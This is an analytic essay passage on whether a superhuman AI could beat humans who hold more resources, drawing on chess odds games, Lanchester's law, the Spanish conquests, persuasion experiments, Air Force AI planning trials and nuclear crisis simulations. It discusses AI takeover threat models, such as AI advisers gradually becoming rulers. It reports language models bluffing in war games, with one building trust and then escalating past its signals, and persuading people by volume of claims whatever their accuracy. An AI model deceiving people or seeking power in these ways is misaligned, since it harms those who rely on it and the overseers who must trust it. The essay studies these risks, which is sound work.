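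The supplement compares this with the stock market. Suppose your uncle buys shares in Nintendo because he likes Super Mario. The people selling to him have heard of Super Mario too, and the price already reflects it. If they hadn't, a fund that noticed would buy the shares until the price rose. The price may still be wrong, but your uncle can't tell whether it is too high or too low. Yudkowsky and Soares call this *relative efficiency*. One player is efficient relative to another if the second can't predict the first one's mistakes. They add that a moderate lead in skill doesn't make a player efficient, because a slightly better chess player still makes blunders that the opponent can recognise.

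This is a good argument against plans that rely on a superhuman opponent overlooking something obvious, such as an airline's plan that works only if its AI-run rival forgets about the school holidays. But relative efficiency doesn't guarantee a win, since both airlines may be equally wrong about the price of fuel in 2045. A system can also be much better than people on average without being relatively efficient. KataGo would beat any professional in an ordinary game, yet it left its ring of stones open to capture when a novice with five minutes' instruction would have defended it. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that KataGo knows only Go, whereas a general system could read about the attack and check itself for similar weaknesses. It might well find some of them.

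The market comparison also has a weakness. Share prices are hard to beat because thousands of traders earn money by finding mistakes in them, and each trade helps correct the mistake. No such crowd would correct an AI chief executive's decisions. Its rivals would look for its mistakes too, but they would have good reason to keep quiet about any they found.

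## How much skill can make up for fewer resources

Suppose the better-managed airline has ten aircraft and its rival has a hundred. The rival can sell tickets below cost for a year and wait for the smaller airline to run out of money. In the gambler's ruin calculation, a player with a small edge and a twentieth of the money usually went broke. The smaller airline therefore needs either a much bigger edge or more resources. An AI system acting on its own would have the same problem, because it would probably start with very little.

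### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players of unequal strength can even out a game by playing at *odds*, where the stronger player starts with some pieces missing. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal used odds to test how many extra pieces an ordinary player needs against a superhuman program. His rating was about 1100, and the program, Stockfish 14, was rated about 3549. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gave him one chance in 1.3 million against it.

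One human player won about nine out of ten games against the chess engine Stockfish when it played without its queen. When it played without its two bishops, they won two games each. When it played without a rook, he needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. When it played without a knight, he lost every game.

He tried to avoid blunders and trade pieces whenever he could. By the usual count (nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn), he started with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, or 30% more. If both sides then lost all their bishops and knights, he would have 27 to 18, or 50% more. Equal trades increased his relative advantage and left Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with.

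titotal concludes that some disadvantages are too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome, and that humanity might have an advantage that large over a hostile AI system if people caught it early. He adds that chess can't tell us how large it would have to be. The advantage also has to belong to someone who can use it. When he was a child, his father could beat him without a queen.

But Stockfish is a poor test of how well skill can replace pieces, because it chooses its moves as if its opponent will play perfectly. A side without a queen loses to perfect play whatever it does, so Stockfish gives little preference to the moves that a human would find hardest to answer. Volunteers trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, specially for odds games, as the project's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes. These versions do far better than Stockfish in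 such games.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event in which strong club players and masters competed for prize money, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela ran on home computers, played up to 12 opponents at once and moved at blitz speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest with a larger handicap, in which Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. Players had three minutes each plus a second a move, and the first to finish ahead of Leela over 30 games would win $300. Both reports come from the team that runs the program.

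| Handicap | Human opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|
| Rook, slow games | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Rook, blitz | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Queen for knight, blitz | Jeffery Xiong, over 2700 at blitz | Lost 14–20 |
| Queen for knight, blitz | Felix Xie, an international master | Won 32–25 |

Xiong, the only player to win the prize, had a losing record on his first day. In Jerusalem, being a rook down cut Leela's lead from the normal 1,000-plus rating points to about 155. Everyone who beat Leela there scored at least 97% for accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost despite scoring over 90%.

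The team estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela at rook odds. How much skill it takes to make up for a missing rook therefore depends on how good the opponent is, and it also depends on how much time they have. By the team's figures, Leela played about 600 rating points better at rook odds when its opponents had a few minutes than when they had hours. The time available varies in business too. An airline's managers have months to decide on a new route but only minutes to respond to a sudden change in fares.

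The results also show that playing well from behind is partly a separate skill. After training a network for odds games, Leela's team made further large gains by changing how the program searches for moves. Leela often kept positions closed or complicated, so its opponents could not easily use their extra pieces. An AI system that had only practised against equals might be much worse at playing from behind.

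### A late start

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks intelligence often matters less as games get more complicated. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, in The Intrinsic Perspective, begins with a chess position where a mediocre player easily beats a superintelligence that has only its king and pawns. Its next example is StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Hoel thinks great human players could consistently beat a superintelligence that started 30 seconds late, because even if it thought a hundred times faster than they do, its mines and factories would not work any faster.

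A short delay can matter because early resources can be used to produce more. Suppose, for simplicity, that both sides' economies keep doubling every minute. A side that starts 30 seconds earlier then always has 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as much as its opponent, and its absolute lead keeps growing.

Hoel did not test the 30-second claim, and a reader of titotal's post gave an example against it. Strategy games often give computer opponents extra resources at higher difficulty levels, and good human players reliably beat them anyway. So StarCraft players can make up for some disadvantages, though surely not all. Hoel's last example is a superintelligence that starts with a single worker while humanity's bases cover the whole map. He is probably right that it would lose if everyone attacked it at once, but people would have to notice it and agree to attack.

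### Lanchester's square law

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much better a smaller army's soldiers would have to be. Suppose armies of *A* and *B* soldiers are shooting at each other. Each soldier in the first army puts enemies out of action at a rate *α*, and each soldier in the second does so at a rate *β*. Each army then loses soldiers in proportion to the number of enemies firing at it:

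d*A*/d*t* = −*βB*

d*B*/d*t* = −*αA*

The quantity *αA*² − *βB*² stays the same throughout the battle, because its rate of change is 2*αA* × (−*βB*) − 2*βB* × (−*αA*), which is zero. If it starts above zero, the second army runs out of soldiers first, and if it starts below zero, the first army does.

An army's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness per soldier times the square of its numbers. To win, an army half the size of its enemy needs soldiers who are more than four times as effective, and an army a tenth of the size needs soldiers who are more than a hundred times as effective. Numbers count twice because a larger army fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more people. If the 1.41-fold lead from a 30-second head start went entirely into soldiers, the late side would need soldiers about twice as effective.

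The same law shows how a good general can win without better soldiers. Suppose 500 soldiers face 1,000 equally good ones. They lose if they fight all 1,000 at once, but they win if their general can catch the enemy in five separate groups of 200. The 500 start with a strength of 250,000 (500 squared), and defeating each group reduces it by 40,000 (200 squared). After five battles they still have a strength of 50,000, which is about 224 soldiers.

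The square law assumes that every soldier can see and shoot at every enemy. If the armies fire blindly into an area, a larger army also offers more targets, so its losses rise with its own numbers as well. Strength is then effectiveness times numbers, rather than numbers squared, and an army half the size needs soldiers only twice as effective to match the larger one. Much the same is true in a narrow pass, where only the front ranks can fight. Both versions of the law leave out terrain, supplies, reinforcements and retreat, and neither applies directly to airlines, which do not compete by destroying each other's aircraft.

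### Numbers and skill in real wars

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle found that the size of a country's economy, population or army predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than a coin toss. He gives more weight to *force employment*, meaning how an army uses the troops and weapons it has.

According to Biddle, the armies that have fought well since 1918 have used much the same methods. Their soldiers spread out, stay under cover and move in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy's heads down. Defenders arrange their positions in depth and keep reserves to send where the attack comes. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, British forces in Normandy had far more tanks than the Germans and controlled the air, but they failed to break through a deep German defence.

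Biddle also argues that better weapons make skill more important, because they do more harm to exposed troops. American forces lost very few people when they attacked Iraq's Republican Guard in 1991. In computer simulations of one of these attacks, American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis avoided their main mistakes, such as digging their positions badly.

This is good evidence that the more skilled side can overcome superior numbers. But the skill Biddle describes is spread across thousands of sergeants and junior officers, who have to learn through years of training when to move and when to stay down. The methods have been in military manuals for about a century, yet many armies still can't carry them out. If an AI general ordered badly trained troops to use cover, most of them could still fail to do it.

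### Money, friends and legal rights

In areas other than war, where money, allies and trust also bring power, Grace sees little evidence that intelligence is a large factor in success. She reports that people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Over a 40-year career, that comes to between $240,000 and $740,000, which is less than some people inherit. She adds that Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

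She also notices that many people who become very successful through their intelligence do so by displaying it, as comedians and novelists do. Scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make choices about the world, get rich or famous less often. If intelligence were so useful for strategy, she would expect using it that way to bring at least as much success as displaying it. She admits the pattern may just reflect which professions give most of the rewards to a few stars.

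An AI system may have even more trouble than a clever person turning intelligence into power. Any money its work earns probably goes to its owners, and people who can't check its goals have a reason to give important jobs to somebody else, even if the system would do them better. An airline's board can solve these problems for its AI chief executive by giving it a budget and the authority to sign contracts, but the board can later withdraw both.

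The usual reply is that an intelligent system can acquire resources, but Grace doubts that this works reliably. She sees no theoretical reason to think that a cleverer party will gain on one that starts with more of everything else. A defender might point to growth rates. A small firm growing by 30% a year would catch up with a rival a thousand times its size growing by 10% in about 41 years, which gives the rival plenty of time to copy it, buy it or lobby against it. The system would do better if it could persuade people to hand over what they already have.

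### Persuasion as a test case

Barak and Edelman are sceptical that greater skill can make up for fewer resources. They point out that an advantage in intelligence helps little when trying to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

The best test so far is by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. These are the average shifts towards the persuader's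 side, compared with a chat about something non-political:

| Persuader | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

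The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted its effect, and whether the claims were true did not seem to matter much.

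In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Their partner was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude raised it by about 21 pence.

These effects faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on new donations.

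The study seriously weakens Barak and Edelman's comparison, because adults, unlike dogs, can follow an argument. It is less clear whether it weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since few people would call giving away 21 pence acting against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues note that they did not test speech, large sums or people who already knew each other, and that experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better than their debaters. The participants were also paid volunteers who had no stake in staying unconvinced and heard nobody argue the other side. An airline that wants a loan has to convince a bank whose staff will lose money if they are wrong and can spend weeks checking its claims. Producing many facts quickly would probably help much less there.

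If both sides in a dispute can use the best models, their persuasive advantages may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that power could then go to the companies that supply the models, since those companies could decide which positions their models argue for.

### Many copies

A canvasser can talk to one person at a time, but a company with enough computers can run a million copies of a model at once. An advantage of 14 pence per conversation adds up to £140,000 over a million conversations. Even a model no better than a canvasser could raise more money than any canvassing firm if a million people were willing to talk to it.

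An AI system's most useful resource may be the number of copies of it running. Bostrom describes three kinds of superintelligence, which come from speed, from many minds working together, and from better thinking. Barak and Edelman compare the first to faster processors and the second to more processors working in parallel. They say that past a certain threshold, a computing system is limited by its total resources rather than by the complexity of each part. Grace likewise thinks that whether AI systems could take over depends on how much thinking they do in total, so systems equal to a million human civilisations probably could, but systems that together slightly outdid von Neumann probably couldn't.

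But copies can't speed up everything. Suppose 90% of the work of planning a new airline route can be split among copies, and the other 10% has to happen in order. With *n* copies, the job takes 0.1 + 0.9/*n* of the original time. A thousand copies finish it about ten times as fast, and a million copies do hardly any better. A faster model can shorten the remaining 10% if it consists of thinking, but not if it consists of waiting for a regulator to answer a letter.

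Copies also need chips and electricity, which somebody else usually owns, so the number of copies a system can run depends on the resources that intelligence was supposed to replace. A large airline, for example, could rent a hundred times as many copies as a small one. But a system that earned more than its computers cost could use the profit to rent more computers, and the number of copies could then grow much faster than any human workforce.

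### Cortés and Pizarro

Small forces have occasionally defeated whole states. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, uses the Spanish conquests in the Americas to argue in a blog post for AI Impacts that a small AI might take over the world with only a moderate advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he had conquered the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor, Atahualpa, at their first meeting. Atahualpa had an army of about 40,000 men nearby, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, part of a history textbook.

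Kokotajlo thinks that Spanish weapons were better, but not by enough to explain this. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that experience also gave the Spaniards an advantage in strategy and diplomacy. Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, for example, while Atahualpa had never dealt with anyone like Pizarro.

But Cortés won with many more than 500 men. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed many of his soldiers. He took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city ready to fight the Aztecs. When he returned to attack the capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. By the square law, if the 1,000 Spaniards had fought 80,000 defenders alone, each would have had to be as effective as 6,400 of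 them. With the allies, the two armies may have been about the same size.

Cortés's allies are evidence for the reply that a clever newcomer can acquire resources. But many of them already resented Aztec rule and had armies of their own, so he did not have to talk contented people into rebelling. Kokotajlo imagines a parallel with AI in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers then gradually become the real rulers. Similarly, the Spaniards in Mexico broke their treaties and took control of their allies as well as the Aztecs.

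Disease also helped the Spaniards. According to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, smallpox contributed as much to the fall of Tenochtitlan as military resources and strategy did. Smallpox probably also killed the previous Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and the civil war that followed divided the empire. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well, and that it played no part in the victories of Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal at about the same time, usually with around a thousand men. That is fair, but Afonso wanted only ports, had ships to retreat to and also relied on local allies. An epidemic can also do harm out of proportion to its death toll if it kills leaders.

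These cases show that a small force can topple a large state, but they are weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, with a force about twice the size of Cortés's. Cortés defeated him and recruited most of his men. Eight years later Narváez landed in Florida and marched inland with about 300 men. He had the same kinds of weapons as Cortés but found no ally like Tlaxcala. Only four of the 300 reached Mexico.

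## What tests of AI in military decisions show

Cortés had to make at least three kinds of decision in Mexico. Placing his few cannons for an attack was *tactical planning*, which means working out how to do a given job with given forces over the next few minutes or hours. After the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan, his decisions about which allies to gather and when to go back were *campaign planning*, which means choosing which operations to carry out, and in what order, over weeks or months. He faced a problem of *crisis strategy* when Narváez came to arrest him, and he had to choose between fighting, bargaining and giving in while guessing what Narváez would do.

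An airline makes similar kinds of decisions when it reassigns crews after a storm, chooses the order in which to open new routes, and considers starting a price war. An AI system might be excellent at reassigning crews but very bad at handling a price war. The clearest military results so far come from tactical planning, partly because it is the easiest of the three kinds of decision to test. An expert can check within an hour whether a plan gives the bombers enough fuel.

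### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

In the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), the US Air Force has software companies build AI tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force ran three rounds in 2025. According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, the tools in the first round worked out which actions against a target were possible, permitted and desirable. In the second round (DASH-2) they matched weapons to targets, and in the third (DASH-3) they generated *courses of action*, which are detailed plans to meet a given objective with given forces.

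In DASH-2, human staff produced three plans for striking a set of targets in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the tools were about 400 times as fast per plan. But some of the AI plans would not have worked. A general on the project said the mistakes were subtle, such as not factoring in the right kind of sensor for the weather, which makes them harder for people to catch.

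The Air Force's own account is more favourable. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. Both accounts can be right if the human plans often failed too. Henley adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so about 30% of at least one tool's recommendations were invalid.

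The AI's speed advantage shrinks once somebody has to check the plans, which the general said people would do for the foreseeable future. If checking a plan takes two minutes, the staff need 22 minutes to produce three checked plans, while the AI and its checker need about 20 minutes for ten. Per plan, the AI is then between three and four times as fast, rather than 400 times. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the gain in speed at 16-fold. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Nobody could check that many, so a commander would depend on the tool to rank the best ones first.

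The AI systems did better in DASH-3. Six companies and one military team built tools, and staff from the US, Canada and Britain took part. The problems ranged from ordinary airstrikes to protecting a drifting, disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans. The people took about 19 minutes, and the AI systems took less than one minute.

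The 97% is the score of the best of several systems, while the 48% is the score of the staff in general. The top scorer in a group is usually lucky as well as good. If seven equally good tools each had an 80% chance of getting any plan right, and each made 30 plans, the best would score about 90%. Luck of this kind can't explain a gap of 49 points. But the best human team might also have scored well above 48%, and the system was superhuman at this task only if it beat that team. The published comparison is still useful to an air force deciding what to buy, because the air force can install the best tool everywhere but can't have its best officer make every plan.

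Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* lists other reasons for caution, most of them from Ohlund. The organisers deliberately put the staff under stress. Most of the staff had trained for air operations, but the problems they were set went well beyond that. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the real networks are secret, everyone worked with unclassified imitations.

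People and machines received the same 20 or so pages of instructions and weapons statistics, but the people forgot or misremembered some of what they read. The company behind the 97% had also reorganised the material so that its software could process it. The tool might have done much worse with the original documents.

Most of these conditions favoured the machines. However, war is also stressful and unfamiliar, and a planner whose base was bombed an hour ago might not reach even 48%. DASH-3 is therefore fairly good evidence that AI tools can outdo ordinary staff who have too much to read and too little time.

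It is weaker evidence of strategic skill, because the score measured whether a plan was workable, not whether it would beat an enemy trying to spoil it. A workable plan can be the one the enemy expects. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so human operators had to add it by hand as closed airfields and delays. And because the scale stops at 100%, only three points above the winner's score, it could not show much more skill than the winner had.

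Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing a plan that crews can carry out. If software did every step with 97% reliability and nobody checked its work, about a third of the finished plans would contain at least one mistake, since 0.97^13 is about 0.67. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force also marked the plans itself, in an experiment meant to support its own modernisation programme.

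The Air Force wants these tools to assist people rather than replace them. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, described some of the output as "80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. The last part of DASH-2 compared staff who had the tools with staff who didn't, but Premise 4 depends on how an AI system working alone compares with staff who use one.

### The rounds of 2026

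In May 2026 the Air Force combined the functions from the three earlier rounds in an experiment called MASH. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could do five or six with the tool. The team had also had a week's practice, so the tool may not account for all of the improvement.

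Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was ongoing and that early trends showed much faster decisions. Neither DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* nor Henley gives a share of valid plans to compare with the 97%.

A later round focused on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others choose. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund said the Air Force was moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" to problems that have no perfect answer. These problems are closer to strategy than anything in DASH-3, but the article includes no scores.

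The Air Force also plans to have AI play the enemy, which would supply the missing opponent. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, intends to use the same planning tools for both sides. But an artificial Chinese commander would fight the way American analysts think a Chinese commander would, and China has not recently fought a major regional war that they could learn from. Niewood also said the service doesn't really know how to include the fog of war, even on its own side. He thinks AI imitations of particular commanders and operators might help.

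### Wargames with an opponent

*WGSR-Bench* (2025), a test of strategic reasoning built on a computer wargame, includes an enemy that moves. In 16 of its scenarios, an agent based on a language model played against the demonstration programs for the red and blue sides. By a simple average, it won 63% of its games against blue and 19% against red. In one scenario it won every game against blue and lost every game against red. The forces may have been unequal, or the red program may have been better. Either way, a single game would have been a poor guide to the agent's ability. The language models available in mid-2025 did worse than people on parts of the test.

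Public tests of campaign planning are harder to find. A campaign lasts for months, and a realistic simulator would have to include supplies, morale and politics at home. The closest test may be one in which a program beat the two best human players at Generals.io, but that game doesn't model food supplies.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Crisis strategy is easier to simulate, at least crudely, because the decisions are few and the players can write them down. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

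On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and the action did not have to match, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, and their 30 options ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, an accident replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not know it was an accident.

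Some of the scenarios had a deadline and others were open-ended. These are the results, leaving out the games against copies:

| Model | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Won 6, lost 0 | Won 2, lost 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Won 0, lost 4 | Won 6, lost 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Won 1, lost 3 | Won 3, lost 5 |

Claude won its open-ended games by building trust and then exploiting it. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At middle levels, which included the first use of nuclear weapons, it escalated further than it had signalled 70% of the time. Its opponents' records showed this pattern, but they didn't adapt to it.

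GPT-5.2 signalled restraint in these games and then showed it, so its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. It lost despite having the larger nuclear arsenal.

In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint became an advantage. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. It had treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness and predicted at most a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened an all-out nuclear attack and won.

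The sample is small, but GPT-5.2's results are unlikely to be luck. All six of its wins came in its eight games with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, six wins scattered at random over its 12 games would all land in those eight only about 3% of the time. It is less certain that the deadlines caused this pattern, because each was tied to a particular scenario, and Payne says he can't fully separate the two effects. Still, anyone choosing between these models as a crisis adviser would need to know what kind of crisis to expect.

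Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. A losing model might reduce the violence, but the mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Threats did not work well either, since the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or attack.

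Never considering concessions does not seem like strategic skill, because a leader who does this will sometimes fight for things that aren't worth fighting for. Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 partly by trading concessions, including a secret American promise to remove missiles from Turkey.

Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier for the models to learn than surrender, or that the models treat any concession as fatal to their reputation. The game may also have encouraged escalation, because every game had a winner, even those that ended in all-out nuclear war. A real government that won such a war might have very little of its country left.

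Since all the players were models, a win shows only that one model beat another, and the winner could still be weak by human standards. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in at least 64% of its games, a rate Payne rightly calls remarkably high by historical standards. But historical leaders faced the real destruction of their cities. Human players might also use nuclear weapons more freely in a game, and only a human group playing the same game could show whether the models were unusual.

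### Comparisons with people

In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same US-China crisis scenario. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted the models' answers. This comparison is now mainly of historical interest because companies have replaced those models several times. Even the models in Payne's study soon became outdated, since research published a month later already used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6.

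*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of graduate students in four crisis simulations, which concerned the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each student group represented a country or an organisation and made one economic, one security and one political choice per round. The models received the same reading and lists of actions as the students.

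In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second, after events had moved on, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each list had three to six options, so someone choosing at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round.

Solopova and colleagues note that agreement with the students doesn't measure the quality of a model's decisions. The students were not experts, and the models could have disagreed with them because the models were right. The study also didn't have models and students play against each other. It does show that a model's first answer can look like a sensible human's and still be a poor predictor of what the model will do next.

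The reasons models gave in Solopova and colleagues' simulations are also hard to reconcile with Payne's results. All six models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability, coordination and reducing risk, with little reference to outwitting an adversary. In Payne's games, models from three of the same companies threatened nuclear war. The difference may come from the models' versions, the prompts or the options available.

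Smaller changes can matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all of Payne's simulations were in English. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. Rewording a crisis simulation's prompt, or rerunning the simulation, can also change their decisions. A good strategist may vary their moves on purpose, but the language of the briefing shouldn't determine whether a country uses nuclear weapons.

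The best recent evidence from games against human opponents is still O'Neill and colleagues' contest, in which untrained people did about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of those people had commanded an army, and nobody has published the same kind of contest with generals.

### AI in actual wars

Armed forces already use AI in combat. In May 2026 Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of the US Air Force's special operations command, said that an AI tool had saved many aircraft in an operation called Epic Fury. He said necessity had pushed the service to apply the machine-learning tools it had (Seck, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, 2026).

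This is a commander's judgement of his own service's tool, and nobody can repeat the same missions without it to compare aircraft losses. If he is right, the benefit is large but tactical. Losing few aircraft does not show that a country was right to start the war.

The same goes for faster targeting, the purpose of most of the DASH tools. If AI lets an army strike 200 targets a day instead of 50, then by Lanchester's square law that could be worth as much as doubling the army, so it could decide a battle. Whether it helps to win the war depends on whether losing those targets makes the enemy more willing to stop. It might not, if the army is hitting empty warehouses because the software finds them most easily. The enemy can also hide its equipment, spread it out or build decoys, so that even good targeting software finds fewer targets worth hitting.

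However, speed at the tactical level can change the strategic problem. If one side can find and destroy most of the other's missiles within an hour, the other side in effect has a deadline of less than an hour for deciding whether to launch them. Payne cites Johnson's 2023 warning that AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence by shortening the time for decisions in this way. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons when it had no deadline, and used them in every game when it did.

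## Firms run by AI against firms run by people with AI

A president with less than an hour to decide whether to launch missiles may have to rely on a machine's judgement. An airline's chief executive usually has weeks, and can ask an AI system for advice, consider it and reject it. According to premise 4, AI systems win even against people who have AI systems of their own, so the executive's extra time and AI advice wouldn't be enough to beat a firm run by AI.

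### The two firms

In Barak and Edelman's thought experiment, a firm with a human chief executive and AI advisers competes against a firm run entirely by AI. Both have excellent AI engineers, so the outcome depends on who decides what the engineers build.

The human chief executive relies on *short-term AI*, which has goals like winning a chess game, designing a cheap bridge for a given amount of traffic, or picking the shares that will do best next week. Short-term AI can act on its own, and includes programs that drive cars or trade shares. *Long-term AI* has goals like maximising a company's market value over the next decade, or a country's income over a generation. Barak and Edelman say a system has a goal if pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of what it did.

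They describe two ways of using AI to run a company. In the "AI Advisor" model, the system simulates the effects of possible decisions and recommends some, but people decide. It has to explain each recommendation in terms they can measure. For example, it might advise an airline to sell seats at a loss on a new route to gain market share, and the managers can then see whether the share rises.

In the "AI CEO" model, the system chooses a company's whole strategy but can't briefly explain why it is good. Barak and Edelman compare this to a chess program that sacrifices its queen because it has an answer to every possible reply. The full justification is a tree of moves far too large for anyone to read. The strategy also works only if the company sticks to it, so people have to follow it blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible boards would accept this, since people can't even agree on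 how good human chief executives are.

An AI chief executive might instead have superhuman intuition that it couldn't explain. Barak and Edelman can't rule this out, but they see no evidence for it in what AI has achieved so far. They add that great executives' intuition is often less about particular decisions than about which measure matters most, such as market share rather than short-term profit.

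They reject the hypothesis that in several key domains, only AI systems with long-term goals will be powerful. If it were true, any company or country that used only short-term AI would fall badly behind. They argue that an AI takeover would require this hypothesis to be true, because a hostile system would have to overpower future people, who will have all the short-term AI they want.

They reject it mainly because they think the distant future is too unpredictable for long-term planning to bring much advantage. They also think people may be able to extract the useful parts of a long-term system without its long-term goals. Their example is AlphaZero, which inspired improvements to Stockfish, a chess program that now beats programs trained the way AlphaZero was. Christiano was not convinced, because he knew of no compelling case of anyone extracting a short-term part from a system with long-term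 goals and didn't see how to do it even in principle. Stockfish's developers borrowed ideas from AlphaZero, which is much easier than extracting a working part.

The human-run firm could make the same decisions as its rival if its chief executive used the same AI system and promptly took all its advice. Barak and Edelman's human-run firm can't do this, because it uses only short-term AI.

### Advice that nobody can check

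Barak and Edelman expect people to be able to check an AI system's reasoning, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. People took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can learn it with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks.

This works well where a proof or an experiment can settle the matter, but less well for strategy, which Barak and Edelman themselves say nobody can judge with confidence until someone has carried it out. An airline's board could follow every step of an argument for moving its main base to Lisbon and still not know whether to believe it.

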